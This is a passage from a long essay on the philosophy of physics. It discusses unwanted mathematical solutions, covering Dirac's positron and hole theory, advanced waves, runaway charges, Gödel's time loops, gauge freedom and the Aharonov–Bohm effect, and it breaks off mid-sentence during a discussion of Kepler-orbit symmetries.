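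Evidence about how positrons are made linked the observed particle to the one Dirac had predicted. Cosmic rays arrive unpredictably, and many physicists distrusted experiments that relied on them. During 1933 several laboratories learned to produce positrons with gamma rays from radioactive sources. At the Solvay Conference in Brussels that October, Curie and Joliot reported further evidence that positive and negative electrons appear in pairs, and Lise Meitner supported Blackett's view that the pairs arise outside the nucleus. Dirac had described the creation of such pairs in 1931. If positrons were only building blocks of protons, they would have had to come out of a nucleus.

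Even so, the discussion in Brussels was mostly critical of the hole theory. Blackett argued that the experiments strongly supported Dirac's theory. Bohr accepted Blackett's conclusion about the positron's charge but not the one about its spin, and Pauli replied that the conclusion about charge was no more certain. Ernest Rutherford regretted that a theory of the positive electron had existed before the experiments began, since it was bound to affect how people saw the results. That worry applies more to Blackett's work than to Anderson's.

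In his printed remarks, Bohr nevertheless praised the "wonderful confirmation" that Dirac's theory had received. The speakers were still correcting their contributions in February 1934, so he may have changed his mind after the meeting. By then physicists had dropped the idea that nuclei contain electrons, and pair creation was helping them think about beta decay. So to settle the matter, physicists had to compare the charge, mass, spin and origin of the particle in the photographs with those of a hole, because a photograph and an equation with an extra set of solutions were not enough.

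### The sea becomes unnecessary

In hole theory, the full sea makes an anti-electron possible. Physicists dropped the sea within a few years and kept the particle. The central step can be shown for a single momentum and spin direction, where there is one state with energy E and one with energy −E.

Let N₊ be the number of electrons in the positive-energy state and N₋ the number in the negative-energy state. By the exclusion principle each is 0 or 1. The totals are

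energy = E·N₊ − E·N₋

charge = −e·N₊ − e·N₋.

Now let n be the number of holes, so that n = 1 − N₋. Replacing N₋ by 1 − n gives

energy = E·N₊ + E·n − E

charge = −e·N₊ + e·n − e.

The terms with n describe a particle of energy E and charge e. The last term in each line, −E or −e, is the full sea's contribution, which is constant. If we subtract it, the formulas no longer refer to a sea, and n counts positrons. We now describe the removal of a negative-energy electron as the creation of a positron with positive energy.

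Heisenberg rewrote the theory in this way in 1934 to eliminate the sea. Wendell Furry and Oppenheimer also worked out a formalism that describes both kinds of particle together, in *On the Theory of the Electron and Positive* (1934). Pauli mocked this style of work as "subtraction physics", and he had a point, because the full theory adds up the constants for infinitely many states, so the amount to subtract is infinite.

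The versions of the theory with and without the sea give the same changes in energy and charge when particles appear or disappear, so these changes cannot show whether the sea exists. One consideration against the sea, given in the UCSD notes, is that the equation is symmetric between electrons and positrons. We could equally well fill space with negative-energy positrons and treat electrons as the holes, so choosing either sea looks arbitrary.

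A stronger objection to the sea comes from bosons, which are particles whose spin is a whole number. The exclusion principle applies to electrons but not to bosons. Any number of bosons can share one state, so they could never fill a negative-energy sea. Yet equations for bosons also have negative-energy solutions, and charged bosons have antiparticles. The positive pion, for example, has spin 0, and its antiparticle is the negative pion. In 1934 Pauli and Victor Weisskopf published a theory of charged spin-0 particles that included both signs of charge and needed no sea. Yajnik concludes that physicists must always reinterpret the negative-energy solutions as normal particles of opposite charge, and that viewing positrons as holes is artificial.

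The bosons show that antiparticles can exist without a sea. This removes the main reason for believing in the sea, though it does not prove that electrons lack one. Saunders writes that nobody now claims the sea exists. This is a slight overstatement, because Oldofredi and Esfeld mention researchers who are still developing the idea within Bohmian mechanics, a version of quantum theory in which particles always have definite positions.

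Dirac's reasoning also applies to solids. In a silicon crystal, electrons almost completely fill a band of energies below a gap of about 1.1 electronvolts. An electron that absorbs enough energy to cross the gap leaves a hole, which moves through the crystal like a positive charge. Here the filled states do contain electrons, which came with the silicon atoms. The mathematics of filled states and holes therefore works for silicon, where the sea of electrons exists, and also for positrons, even though almost all physicists have decided that Dirac's sea does not exist.

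Ernst Stueckelberg and Richard Feynman avoided the sea from the start by treating a negative-energy solution as a positive-energy particle going backwards in time. This works because the wave contains energy and time only as the product E × t, which stays the same if both change sign. Physicists today use the idea mainly as an aid to calculation and teaching.

The solutions that Dirac wanted to reject seemed at first to describe electrons with negative energy, which no experiment has ever found. In modern quantum field theory, these solutions help to describe positrons, whose energy is positive. A rule to accept every solution at face value would have failed here, as would a rule to discard every solution with negative energy.

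### Did the mathematics lead the way?

Philosophers disagree about what the positron shows. In a 1998 book, Mark Steiner argued that physicists discover laws by following mathematical form. They notice that a piece of mathematics with no physical meaning formally resembles a theory that has one, and they guess that nature follows that mathematics too. He thought the success of such guesses needed an explanation. Bueno and French reply that surplus structure has no heuristic force by itself, citing the positron as one case. According to Peressini, they hold that "the crucial work was done by interpreting the mathematical formalism", and that Dirac had physical reasons for his interpretation.

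Parts of the history favour Steiner. Dirac found his equation largely through formal requirements, namely that it contain E to the first power and take the same form for all observers in steady motion. The negative energies were unintended, and for three years nobody could remove them. The historian Aaron Sidney Wright (2016), who worked from Dirac's papers, argues that mathematical beauty was a factor in the development of hole theory. In 1931 Dirac also extended the idea by analogy, supposing that protons have negative-energy states too, and so predicted an antiproton, which experimenters at Berkeley produced in 1955.

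The Klein–Gordon equation is strong evidence that the mere presence of negative-energy solutions could not guide physicists to a new particle. It had such solutions in 1926, two years before Dirac's equation did, and they led nobody to predict one. According to Cretu, physicists did not study the negative energies carefully at that stage because the equation had other problems, including its failure to give the right details of the hydrogen spectrum. The negative energies became urgent only when they appeared in an equation that agreed with experiment.

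Dirac's route to the anti-electron also depended on physical assumptions at nearly every step. The equation for one electron does not contain the exclusion principle or imply that the negative-energy states are full. Without those two assumptions there are no holes, and so no anti-electron in Dirac's sense. Bueno and French seem to be right on this point.

But physical reasons also led Dirac astray. He took the holes for protons because he knew of no other positive particle and wanted matter to be simple. One of the arguments that corrected him was Weyl's. Before anyone had measured a hole's mass, Weyl used a symmetry of the equation to argue that it must equal the electron's. His argument worked only because Dirac had already decided that holes were particles, so it does not contradict the claim that surplus structure alone is no reason to believe in a real counterpart. But it does suggest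 that the claim is easy to overstate, because once physicists had interpreted the solutions physically, they could learn a good deal from the mathematics about what the counterpart had to be like.

Another part of the 1931 paper makes it harder to treat mathematical form as a sufficient guide to what is real. As *P.A.M. Dirac* (2010) notes, Dirac predicted antimatter in the same paper as the magnetic monopole, a particle that would carry a single north or south magnetic pole. He had shown that quantum theory allows such a particle, but physicists have searched for monopoles ever since and have not confirmed one.

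## Solutions still in dispute: advanced waves, runaway charges and time loops

Well-tested physics allows other things besides the magnetic monopole that nobody has observed. James Clerk Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism have solutions in which a wave reaches a distant point before its source has moved. The classical equation for a radiating electron has solutions in which the electron accelerates for ever with nothing pushing it, and Einstein's equations for gravity have solutions in which travellers return to their own past. Most physicists set all three aside, but they disagree about what justifies this.

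### Waves that arrive early

When someone shakes an electric charge, an electromagnetic wave spreads out from it at the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. Suppose the shake happens at noon and a detector stands 300,000 kilometres away. In the retarded solution of Maxwell's equations, the field at the detector at time t depends on what the charge was doing at t − d/c, where d is the distance and c the speed of light, so the disturbance arrives one second after noon. Maxwell's equations also have an advanced solution, in which the field depends on what the charge will be doing at t + d/c, so the disturbance passes the detector one second before noon.

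The equations permit both outgoing and incoming waves because they do not distinguish the two directions of time. If we film a wave spreading out from a charge and run the film backwards, we see a wave closing in on the charge, which also satisfies the equations.

Hubert and Sebens (2022), in *Absorbing the Arrow of Electromagnetic Radiation*, point out that we can equally describe the advanced solution as a wide wave that comes in from far away, shrinks towards the charge and transfers its energy to the charge at noon, rather than as a wave that arrives before its emission. The cause then comes before the effect as usual. Converging waves can be made in practice, at least on water, by moving a large floating ring up and down on a calm pond, which sends a wave inwards from the ring, but nobody sees light converge on a charge spontaneously.

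It is also harder than it looks to delete the advanced waves, because any electromagnetic field F can be written in two ways:

F = F_ret + F_in = F_adv + F_out.

Here F_ret and F_adv are the retarded and advanced fields of the charges, F_in is radiation that no earlier charge emitted, and F_out is radiation that no later charge will absorb. Suppose the wave from our shaken charge has strength 6 at the detector, and there is no other radiation. One second after noon the total field is 6, which can be written either as F_ret = 6 plus F_in = 0 or as F_adv = 0 plus F_out = 6. One second before noon the total is 0, which in the advanced description is the sum of F_adv = 6 and F_out = −6. The advanced term is nonzero even though nothing reached the detector early. Earman, in *Sharpening the Electromagnetic Arrow(s) of Time*, warns that much of the literature mistakes two descriptions of one field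 for two different fields.

### Ritz, Einstein and the boundary condition

In April 1909 Ritz and Einstein published a joint statement of their disagreement, *On the Present Status of the Radiation Problem*. Walther Ritz, a Swiss physicist, thought that only retarded waves were admissible. Experience shows that radiation is irreversible, and he wanted the basic equations to express this. He considered the restriction to retarded waves one of the roots of the second law of thermodynamics, by which heat flows from hot things to cold ones and not back. Einstein believed that irreversibility came entirely from probability.

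Ritz had a good argument that starting from the retarded form is more economical. According to *Two Mathematically Equivalent Versions of Maxwell's Equations* (2010), he objected that the field equations have infinitely many solutions that conflict with experiment, and that physicists have to bring in the retarded form anyway to eliminate them. Earman thinks that Ritz and Einstein were partly arguing about different theories. Ritz wanted to abolish the field and have charges act on one another directly after a delay. In such a theory, retarded and advanced action give different predictions, so the restriction to retarded action is a real physical law. Einstein was defending the field theory, where the two forms can describe the same field. Earman rejects Ritz's claim about the second law, because thermodynamics also holds for electrically neutral matter.

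Einstein's own position wavered somewhat. Later in 1909 he wrote that the elementary process of emitting light is not reversible, which sounds closer to Ritz's view.

Physicists who keep the field can still add a law in Ritz's spirit, the Sommerfeld radiation condition, which sets F_in to zero everywhere, so that all radiation comes from charges at earlier times. David Griffiths's widely used textbook defends using retarded waves by saying that advanced ones violate causality. Hubert and Sebens reply that a converging wave can cause the charge to move, with the cause coming before the effect as usual. They add that anyone who insists that charges must create all fields is already assuming the radiation condition, which is what is in dispute. Earman complains that textbooks appeal to "causality" without explaining what it requires beyond Maxwell's equations.

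The philosopher Mathias Frisch offered a better defence. We accept Maxwell's equations because they explain and predict what we observe, and he argued that we have the same kind of reason to accept the radiation condition, because it helps explain why waves spread out. Hubert and Sebens grant that this argument would be decisive if nothing else could explain why waves spread out. But the condition can't explain this alone. If a shell of matter surrounds a charge, the thermal motions of its particles could, by an extraordinary coincidence, fall into step and send a wave inwards. Every part of this wave comes from a charge at an earlier time, so the condition allows it. To explain why we never see such a wave, we have to add that the coincidence is improbable.

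Hubert and Sebens would therefore drop the radiation condition and rely on probability throughout. They assume that the early universe was in a state from which coordinated converging waves were overwhelmingly unlikely to develop. The same assumption explains why ice melts in a warm drink and why air never leaks back into a punctured tyre. They admit that they cannot yet state the probabilities in detail, since describing the early universe requires quantum theory. They also don't claim that observation favours their account over the radiation condition. If they are right, converging light is possible but extremely unlikely.

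### Keeping the advanced waves

Wheeler and Feynman (1945), in *Interaction with the Absorber as the Mechanism of Radiation*, instead built advanced effects into every interaction. Their theory has no independent field. Each charge acts on all the others but not on itself, and its action is half retarded and half advanced. They also assumed that the surrounding matter eventually absorbs all radiation.

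When the shaken charge's retarded half-wave reaches the absorber, it moves the particles there, and they produce their own half-waves. Their advanced half-waves travel backwards in time and converge on the source at the moment of the shake. If the full wave we ordinarily observe has strength 1, the contributions near the source are as follows.

| | Before the shake | After the shake |
|---|---|---|
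| From the source | ½ | ½ |
| From the absorber | −½ | ½ |
| Total | 0 | 1 |

So the early wave cancels and the later one has full strength. The absorber also exerts a force on the source, just strong enough to remove the energy that the absorber gains. Physicists already knew that such a force existed, because it takes electrical power to drive a radio antenna, but earlier theories of direct action between charges had not accounted for it. The advanced waves are therefore useful in Wheeler and Feynman's theory, because they explain this force.

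The cancellation does not explain why radiation runs in one direction. Wheeler and Feynman showed that exchanging the roles of the retarded and advanced waves gives an equally valid equation in which the force has the opposite sign. To choose between the two equations, they assumed that the absorber's particles were at rest or moving at random before the shake. They wrote that the small probability of any other starting state was "our only basis" for excluding the reverse process, and so they sided with Einstein.

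Absorption also has to be complete. If the absorber has two openings to empty space on opposite sides of the source, a test charge in one opening is disturbed both before and after the source is shaken. Hoyle and Narlikar, in *Cosmology and action-at-a-distance electrodynamics*, found that none of the Friedmann models, the standard family of expanding universes, meets the theory's requirements. The steady-state models they favoured do, but few cosmologists accept those models.

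The theory still has defenders. Lazarovici (2018), in *Against Fields*, calls it the most cogent formulation of classical electrodynamics, largely because charges in it do not act on themselves. Bauer, Deckert and colleagues (2013), in *On irreversibility and radiation in classical electrodynamics of point particles*, think its reference to the absorber often leads people to misunderstand it. Earman is less impressed, and notes that Feynman later helped create quantum electrodynamics, a field theory.

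If all radiation is absorbed, the theory gives the same observable results as ordinary electrodynamics with retarded waves only. The theory has advanced action occurring everywhere and cancelling, while in ordinary electrodynamics it never occurs. We cannot tell from existing observations which is right, much as physicists could not tell from changes in energy and charge whether Dirac's sea existed.

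### Charges that run away

A radiating charge loses energy, so a force must act on it to slow it down. The Abraham–Lorentz equation, named after Max Abraham and Hendrik Lorentz, represents this force by an extra term in Newton's law:

ma = F + mτ(da/dt).

Here m is the mass of the charge, a its acceleration and F the external force. For an electron the constant τ is about 6.3 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds. If F = 0, the equation reduces to a = τ(da/dt), with the solution

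a = a₀e^(t/τ),

where a₀ is the acceleration at t = 0. Unless a₀ is exactly zero, the acceleration grows by a factor of about 2.7 in every interval τ. After 100 such intervals, which is still less than a billionth of a trillionth of a second, it has grown by a factor of more than 10⁴³.

We might simply require that the electron never run away. Suppose a constant force F starts to act at t = 0. From then on the solution is

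a = F/m + (a₀ − F/m)e^(t/τ).

The growing part disappears only if a₀ = F/m, so the electron must already have its full acceleration at the instant the force begins. Before t = 0 there is no force and the earlier solution applies, which gives a = (F/m)e^(t/τ). The acceleration is therefore already 37 per cent of its final value at t = −τ, before anything has pushed the electron. If we instead set a₀ = 0, so that the electron doesn't accelerate early, it runs away in the direction opposite to the push. In *Elimination of Pathological Solutions of the Abraham-Lorentz Equation of Motion*, Shaw (2022) describes the choice as one between runaways, which violate the conservation of energy, and acceleration in advance, which violates causality.

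Lev Landau and Evgeny Lifshitz found a way to avoid both. The extra term is normally tiny, so ma is nearly equal to F, and m(da/dt) is nearly equal to dF/dt. Putting this into the extra term gives

ma = F + τ(dF/dt).

Now the acceleration depends only on the force and on how fast the force is changing, so the charge doesn't accelerate before the force begins or after it ends. Even if the force rises steadily to its full value in a millionth of a billionth of a second, the correction is only about six billionths of the full force. *Aspects of electromagnetic radiation reaction in strong fields* (2014) reports that physicists generally accept this equation as the correct classical one for a slow-moving point charge, if the external fields are weak enough and vary slowly enough.

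Shaw asks how an approximation can be better than the original equation. Part of the answer is that the original is also an approximation. Lorentz treated the charge as a small body whose parts act on one another, and he obtained the force as a series in powers of the body's radius. The Abraham–Lorentz equation keeps the first term of that series. According to Wheeler and Feynman, the later terms depend on the body's assumed structure and matter more as the motion changes faster. A runaway changes greatly within τ, the time light takes to travel about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres, roughly the width of a proton. Because F is zero in a runaway, the supposedly small correction also equals the whole of ma.

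This answer does not cover an electron that is a perfect point. In 1938 Dirac derived the relativistic version of the equation for a point charge, which has no radius, so there is no series to cut short. But no classical equation for the electron should hold at times as short as τ. Quantum effects take over at roughly 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ seconds, which is Planck's reduced constant divided by the electron's rest energy, and τ is about 200 times shorter. Runaways are therefore best seen as the result of using a good equation beyond its range.

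The answer is less clear from the mathematics alone. Bild, Deckert and Ruhl (2019), in *Radiation reaction in classical electrodynamics*, note that almost all solutions of the relativistic equation are unstable. According to *Charged particle motion and radiation in strong electromagnetic fields* (2021), any small deviation from the rare well-behaved solutions grows into a runaway. A rule that kept the typical solutions would therefore keep the wrong ones. The Landau–Lifshitz equation is the first in an infinite series of finer approximations, but the series diverges, meaning its sum does not settle on a value. There are methods for assigning a value to such a series. Zhang (2013), in *Pre-acceleration from Landau-Lifshitz Series*, found that doing so brings back both the runaways and the early acceleration. Ekman (2021), in *Reduction of Order and Transseries Structure of Radiation Reaction*,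 found that it eliminates the runaways, though a different formulation of the procedure can retain them.

The Landau–Lifshitz equation also has limits. According to *Radiation reaction in strong fields from an alternative perspective* (2014), the force due to an electron's own radiation may exceed the force from the laser pulse in very intense lasers. Replacing ma with F would then no longer be justified.

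### Paths that return to their own past

Einstein's theory of general relativity describes gravity as the geometry of space and time, and each solution of its equations describes a possible universe. In 1949 the logician Kurt Gödel published a solution in which matter everywhere rotates. Some paths in his universe loop back to their own starting point in space and time. A traveller who follows one always moves slower than light and sees their own clock run forwards, yet arrives back at the place and moment of departure.

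In relativity we can test whether a path is open to a traveller by taking each short step and subtracting the square of the distance covered from the square of the distance light would cover in the same time. The result must be positive. In Gödel's universe, take a circle around an axis of rotation, with the time coordinate held fixed. The result for each step has the same sign as

s²(s² − 1),

where s is zero on the axis and grows with distance from it. At s = ½ this is −3/16, so the circle is an ordinary loop in space that nobody could travel in no time. At s = 2 it is 12. The geometry has tilted so far that a traveller can go round the circle, and the time coordinate at the end is the same as at the start. Every point in Gödel's universe is equivalent to every other, so such loops pass through all of them.

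The paradoxes that often lead people to reject these solutions don't show that time loops are impossible. A traveller who killed their younger self could not have grown up to make the journey, so no such history can occur. But a history in which the traveller returns and does no harm contains no contradiction.

Our universe is expanding and Gödel's is not, so we have good reason to deny that his solution describes ours. But Einstein's equations have many other solutions with closed paths in time. In 1992 Stephen Hawking proposed that the laws of physics prevent all such paths from forming, an idea called the chronology protection conjecture. He argued that as a loop was about to form, the energy of quantum fields would grow without limit, and the gravity of that energy would disrupt the loop.

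Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture. Hawking's argument combines quantum fields with a classical spacetime, and this combination becomes unreliable at the extreme energies on which the argument depends. Physicists would probably need a quantum theory of gravity to settle the matter, and they have no established one. In a 1993 survey, Kip Thorne found no compelling physical reason to forbid the loops. Quale (2011), in *On the Role of Mathematics in Physics*, knew of no later work that seriously challenged this conclusion. Even a proof of Hawking's conjecture might not rule out Gödel's universe, because the loops there never form but have always existed.

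### When a restriction is justified

Quale gives a useful test for restrictions of this kind. A new condition is ad hoc if its only effect is to remove the solutions that physicists dislike. To justify the condition, physicists have to connect it with other parts of the theory, for instance by showing that it has observable consequences.

The Landau–Lifshitz restriction to weak, slowly varying forces passes. It follows from treating the radiation term as small in the derivation, and experimenters can use it to identify where the equation might fail. The assumption about the early universe passes too, because physicists already need it to explain melting ice. Starting the clock for a falling ball when the hand lets go also passes, because there is evidence about the hand that is independent of the unwanted root.

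The radiation condition is a harder case because it does more than exclude converging waves. It forbids all radiation without a source, including radiation that would not converge on anything, but nobody can currently check this broader claim. Without Hawking's argument, chronology protection is little more than a wish that there be no time loops. The calculation about quantum fields is meant to support it independently, so the case for chronology protection depends on whether that calculation still holds in a better theory.

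Quale's test needs an addition, because a condition can have consequences and still be a bad one. Choosing a₀ to suppress the runaway solutions makes the charge accelerate before the force acts, which is a reason to reject that choice. It also requires knowing the future, because the value of a₀ depends on a force that has not yet begun to act.

### Quale's case against realism

Quale thinks that unphysical solutions are a problem for realism. He describes realists as seeking the objectively true mathematical description of the world, which should include a model of every physical system and no models of systems that could not exist. Descriptions that allow advanced waves and Gödel's universe do not meet this standard, and he thinks physicists' attempts to remove these solutions have failed. He prefers radical constructivism, which holds that the world has no structure of its own and that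 physicists impose one to make useful predictions. On this view, an unwanted solution shows only that the mathematics is not useful for part of the task.

A realist can reply that a theory can be true even if some of its solutions never occur. Newton's laws allow a ball to leave a tower at any speed, and the fact that nobody will ever throw one at some of those speeds is no evidence against them. The laws imply only that whatever happens will be one of their solutions, and which one happens depends on the initial conditions.

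This reply works well for converging light, if Hubert and Sebens are right that the laws allow it but the starting conditions make it improbable. It also works for Gödel's universe as a whole, because Einstein's equations describe many universes and we live in only one.

It does not work for runaways, because no starting condition makes them acceptable. An isolated electron that gained energy without limit would break a law that physicists trust more than the Abraham–Lorentz equation. Realists must concede that the equation is false as a complete account of the electron. They can still hold that it is approximately true for slow changes, which is all that most of them claim for classical physics. Quale's argument is strong only against a realist who believes a current theory is exactly right in every part.

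Realists still have to account for the time loops that Einstein's equations allow. If loops could form in our universe but happen not to, realists can give the same reply as for unthrown balls. If loops could not form, the equations omit whatever rules them out, and nobody knows what that is.

Constructivists still face these questions. Physicists have less freedom than the composer to whom Quale compares them. A composer can impose any order on notes that had none, but Wheeler and Feynman could not choose how much power an antenna needs. A constructivist engineer designing an antenna also has to use the retarded solution rather than the advanced one, and still needs a reason for preferring it.

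## Potentials, coordinates and symmetry

Advanced waves, runaway charges and time loops are whole solutions that physicists may want to reject. But even a solution that everyone accepts can have parts that correspond to nothing in its target, like the grid lines on a town map. The most ambitious formal proposal for identifying these parts is that an element of a solution has a real counterpart only if the theory's symmetries leave it unchanged. This works very well in some cases.

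### A singularity that belongs to the coordinates

In 1916 the German astronomer Karl Schwarzschild published a solution of Einstein's equations for the empty space around a spherical mass M. It labels places by a coordinate r. A small step dr directly away from the mass covers a distance of

dr ÷ √(1 − r_s/r), with r_s = 2GM/c²,

where G is Newton's gravitational constant. For a mass equal to the Sun's, r_s is about 3 kilometres. The formula holds only outside the matter, and the Sun is far bigger than that, so it causes no trouble there. But a black hole has all its mass inside r_s, and at r = r_s the formula divides by zero.

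An infinite result like this can come from the way we label places. Suppose we label the points of a straight road by u = x³, where x is the distance in metres from a gate. A small step du then covers du/(3x²) metres, which is infinite at the gate, although the road there is ordinary.

To find out whether r_s is like the gate, physicists calculate something that doesn't depend on the labels. The Kretschmann scalar combines the components of spacetime's curvature into one number, which has the same value at a given point in every coordinate system. For Schwarzschild's solution it is

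K = 12r_s²/r⁶.

With r_s = 3 km, K is about 0.15 per km⁴ at r = r_s. It is a million times larger at a tenth of that radius and grows without limit as r approaches zero. So no change of coordinates can remove the singularity at r = 0, but one might remove the singularity at r_s. In 1933 the Belgian physicist Georges Lemaître published coordinates that are smooth at r_s and concluded that the singularity there was fictitious.

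Lemaître's coordinates were needed because finite curvature doesn't prove that a point is harmless. A paper cone has zero curvature right up to its tip, but the tip is a real defect in the surface. Something physical can still happen at a coordinate singularity. The surface r = r_s is the black hole's horizon, and no light escapes from inside it.

The infinity at r = 0 passes the test, since it appears in every coordinate system, but most physicists doubt that it has a real counterpart. They expect general relativity to fail before the curvature becomes infinite, much as the classical equation for a radiating electron fails at very short times. So staying the same under a change of description may be necessary for having a real counterpart, but it isn't sufficient.

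### The invariance rule

Møller-Nielsen (2016), in *Invariance, Interpretation, and Motivation*, discusses the general version of this idea, the "Invariance Principle", which says that only quantities invariant under our theories' symmetries are physically real. He counts Dirac, Weyl and the philosopher Robert Nozick among its supporters.

His main example is Newton's absolute space, which gives every object an absolute velocity. Suppose two boats are moving east at 3 and 5 m/s. If we add 10 m/s eastward to the velocity of everything in the universe, they move at 13 and 15 m/s. Newton's laws still hold, and no experiment could reveal the change. Because absolute velocities change under this symmetry, they correspond to nothing real under the rule. The 2 m/s difference between the boats stays the same, as do their accelerations, so these can correspond to something real.

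If we can define a symmetry in purely mathematical terms, this is a formal rule in the wide sense. It also gives the right answer for absolute velocity.

### A potential with too many values

Physicists often calculate a magnetic field B from a vector potential A, which has a size and a direction at every point. B is the curl of A, which measures how much A circulates around each point.

A uniform magnetic field of 1 tesla points straight up from a floor, and x and y are distances along the floor in metres. The potentials (0, x) and (−y, 0) both give this field. Both have a circulation of 1 everywhere, where circulation is the rate at which the second component changes with x minus the rate at which the first changes with y. But at x = 3, y = 2, the first potential is (0, 3) and the second is (−2, 0).

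In general, we can replace

A → A + ∇χ,

where χ is any smooth function of position and ∇χ is its slope in each direction. This doesn't change B, because a slope has no circulation: somebody who walks around a hillside and returns to the start has climbed exactly as much as they have descended. In the example, χ = xy has slope (y, x), and adding this to (−y, 0) gives (0, x). This is gauge freedom, the possibility of changing some quantities in a theory without changing anything it predicts. (If χ also changes with time, the electric potential has to change to compensate.)

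The rule implies that the field has a counterpart but the value of the potential at a point does not. Møller-Nielsen agrees about the classical theory and treats the potential as a convenient shorthand for the field.

One quantity built from the potential stays the same. If we walk anticlockwise around a one-metre square on the floor, starting from x = 0, y = 0, and add up the part of A that points along our path, we get 1 with either potential. With (0, x), only the edge at x = 1 contributes, and with (−y, 0), only the edge at y = 1 does. This total equals the magnetic flux through the square, which is the field times the area. Adding the slope of χ to A doesn't change the total around any closed loop. In classical physics nobody needs this total as a separate quantity, because the force on a charge depends only on the fields where the charge is.

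### Electrons around a shielded magnet

In quantum theory the potential matters more. In 1959 Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm proposed splitting a beam of electrons in two, sending the halves around opposite sides of a long coil, and letting them meet again. The coil confines the magnetic field, so the electrons travel only where the field is zero (Matteucci, 2018, *The Aharonov-Bohm effect, controversial features of a long-standing debate*). Aharonov and Bohm predicted that the flux in the coil would still shift the pattern of bright and dark fringes where the two halves overlap. This effect was already implicit in Schrödinger's equation of 1926 (Physics Today, 2009).

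The same article, *The Aharonov–Bohm effects*, includes a picture that lets us work out the size of the shift. Suppose a wide beam of electrons, each with charge q, speed v and momentum p, meets a magnetised bar. Some electrons pass through the bar and others pass on either side. The field B in the bar pushes the electrons inside it sideways with a force qvB. If the bar is L metres thick, the push lasts for L/v seconds and gives them a sideways momentum of qBL. Their part of the wavefront therefore tilts by an angle of about qBL/p. If the bar has width w, the tilt puts one end of this part ahead of the other by wqBL/p.

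The wavefront has to stay in one piece, so the waves that passed on one side of the bar now lag behind those on the other by the same distance, although the field never touched either. A full wavelength is h/p, where h is Planck's constant, and corresponds to a phase of 2π. Dividing the lag by the wavelength and multiplying by 2π gives a phase shift of

2πqBLw/h = qΦ/ħ,

where Φ = BLw is the flux in the bar and ħ = h/2π.

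This argument relies on electrons that pass through the field, but the vector potential A gives the same answer without them. According to Schrödinger's equation, a wave that travels along a path gains an extra phase of q/ħ times the sum of A along that path. The phase difference between the two paths is then q/ħ times the sum of A around the closed loop they form, which is qΦ/ħ. Outside a long coil the field is zero, but the potential circulates around the coil with strength Φ/(2πr) at a distance r from its axis. Multiplying by the circumference, 2πr, gives Φ at every distance. A gauge transformation changes the phase on both paths by the same amount, so the difference stays the same.

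Early experiments supported the prediction, but sceptics suspected that some of the field had leaked out. A real coil has ends, and its field spreads around them. Akira Tonomura of the electronics company Hitachi used a ring-shaped magnet, which has no ends. Hitachi reports that critics objected that the electrons touched the magnet in his first version, so a leaking field might have caused the shift.

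In 1986 Tonomura and his colleagues made a magnetic ring six micrometres across and covered it with niobium, which superconducts at the 5 kelvin they used and so confines the magnetic field. A layer of copper kept the electrons out of the magnet. One electron beam passed through the hole in the ring and another passed outside it, and they compared the phases of the two waves by electron holography. The phase shift was either 0 or π, depending on the ring.

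These values also show that the shielding worked. A superconducting ring can trap flux only in whole multiples of h/2e, where e is the size of the electron's charge. With Φ = nh/2e, the formula gives a shift of nπ. If n is even, the waves end up in step, as if there were no shift, and if n is odd, they end up half a wavelength apart. A leaking ring could have given any value in between. *Electron holography and Aharonov-Bohm effect*, a later paper on the work at Hitachi, argues that a shift of exactly π indicates quantised flux, and so a fully enclosed field.

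IEEE CSC (2023), in an account of Tonomura's career, treats the result as definitive, while Healey, in *Some more recent ideas about the Aharonov-Bohm effect*, calls the evidence "convincing if not conclusive". The main dispute is now about what the shift means.

### Three interpretations of one phase shift

We could say that only the magnetic field is real, and that the field inside the ring affects electrons outside it. The field is the same in every gauge, so this interpretation is consistent with the symmetry. But it requires action at a distance, which many physicists hoped fields would eliminate.

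We could instead say that the potential is real and acts on the electrons where they are. The rule forbids us from singling out one potential as the true one, because no experiment could tell us whether the potential at a point was (0, 3) or (−2, 0). But a defender of this view can say that potentials related by a gauge transformation are different descriptions of one thing, much as two maps may put the same hill at 120 and 150 metres because they measure height from different levels. What these potentials share doesn't depend on the gauge, so this version respects the symmetry too.

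Or we could say that only the sums of the potential around closed loops are real. These don't depend on the gauge either. The sum is Φ for a loop that goes through the hole in Tonomura's ring and back around the outside, and zero for a loop that stays on one side. The drawback is that nothing real at any single point outside the magnet would then depend on the flux. Every small loop there has a sum of zero, as it would without the magnet, and only loops through the hole have a different sum.

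All three interpretations give a shift of qΦ/ħ, so we can't use the rule or the experiment to choose between them. The rule does exclude the claim that there is one true potential, but to narrow the choice further we need other preferences about how the world works. A physicist who insists that causes act locally has a reason to reject action at a distance. Someone who thinks the properties of a region must depend on what is at each point in it will dislike the loops.

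### Orbits connected by a hidden symmetry

The rule also depends on a definition of symmetry. Belot (2013), in *Symmetry and Equivalence*, argues that the usual formal definitions count too much as a symmetry. He applies them to solutions rather than quantities. Two solutions are physically equivalent if they are equally suitable for representing any given situation. Many philosophers have assumed that a symmetry connects two solutions if and only if they are physically equivalent.

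The simplest definition of a symmetry is any transformation that turns solutions into solutions. One such transformation swaps the motion of a ball dropped from 20 metres with that of a ball thrown upward at 50 m/s and leaves every other motion unchanged. By this definition it is a symmetry, so the two motions would have to be physically equivalent. The same construction works for any pair of solutions, so all of a theory's solutions would be physically equivalent. Requiring the transformations to be smooth does little to solve this problem.

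Mathematicians' stricter definitions of symmetry also fail. One allows only transformations that come from smoothly changing the theory's variables, such as position and time. For example, suppose a weight on a spring has position a cos t + b sin t at time t. Symmetries in this stricter sense can change a and b to any values, so they relate a weight that never moves to one that bounces for ever. Maxwell's equations for empty space have a similar problem. The sum of any two solutions is also a solution, so adding a radio wave is a symmetry, and it relates empty space to space full of radio waves.

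Physicists can rule out some of these cases by requiring a symmetry to preserve the Hamiltonian, the function that gives a system's energy. This separates the still weight from the bouncing one, since their energies differ. But this requirement also excludes some transformations we want to keep. Adding 10 m/s to the velocity of everything is the standard example of a change that makes no physical difference, yet it doesn't count as a symmetry under this requirement because it changes the kinetic energy.

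The stricter definition still admits too much. In the Kepler problem, a planet moves under the gravity of a fixed sun, and its energy depends only on the length of its orbit's long axis. The orbit's eccentricity, e, is 0 for a circle and closer to 1 for more elongated ellipses. Suppose one orbit is circular and another has e = 0.8, and both have a long axis of 300 million kilometres. On the circular orbit, the planet is always 150 million kilometres from its sun. On the other, its distance varies between 30 and 270 million kilometres, and the sunlight it receives varies by a factor of 81.

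A symmetry of the Hamiltonian connects these two orbits. Let ℓ be the planet's angular momentum divided by that of the circular orbit with the same energy. Then

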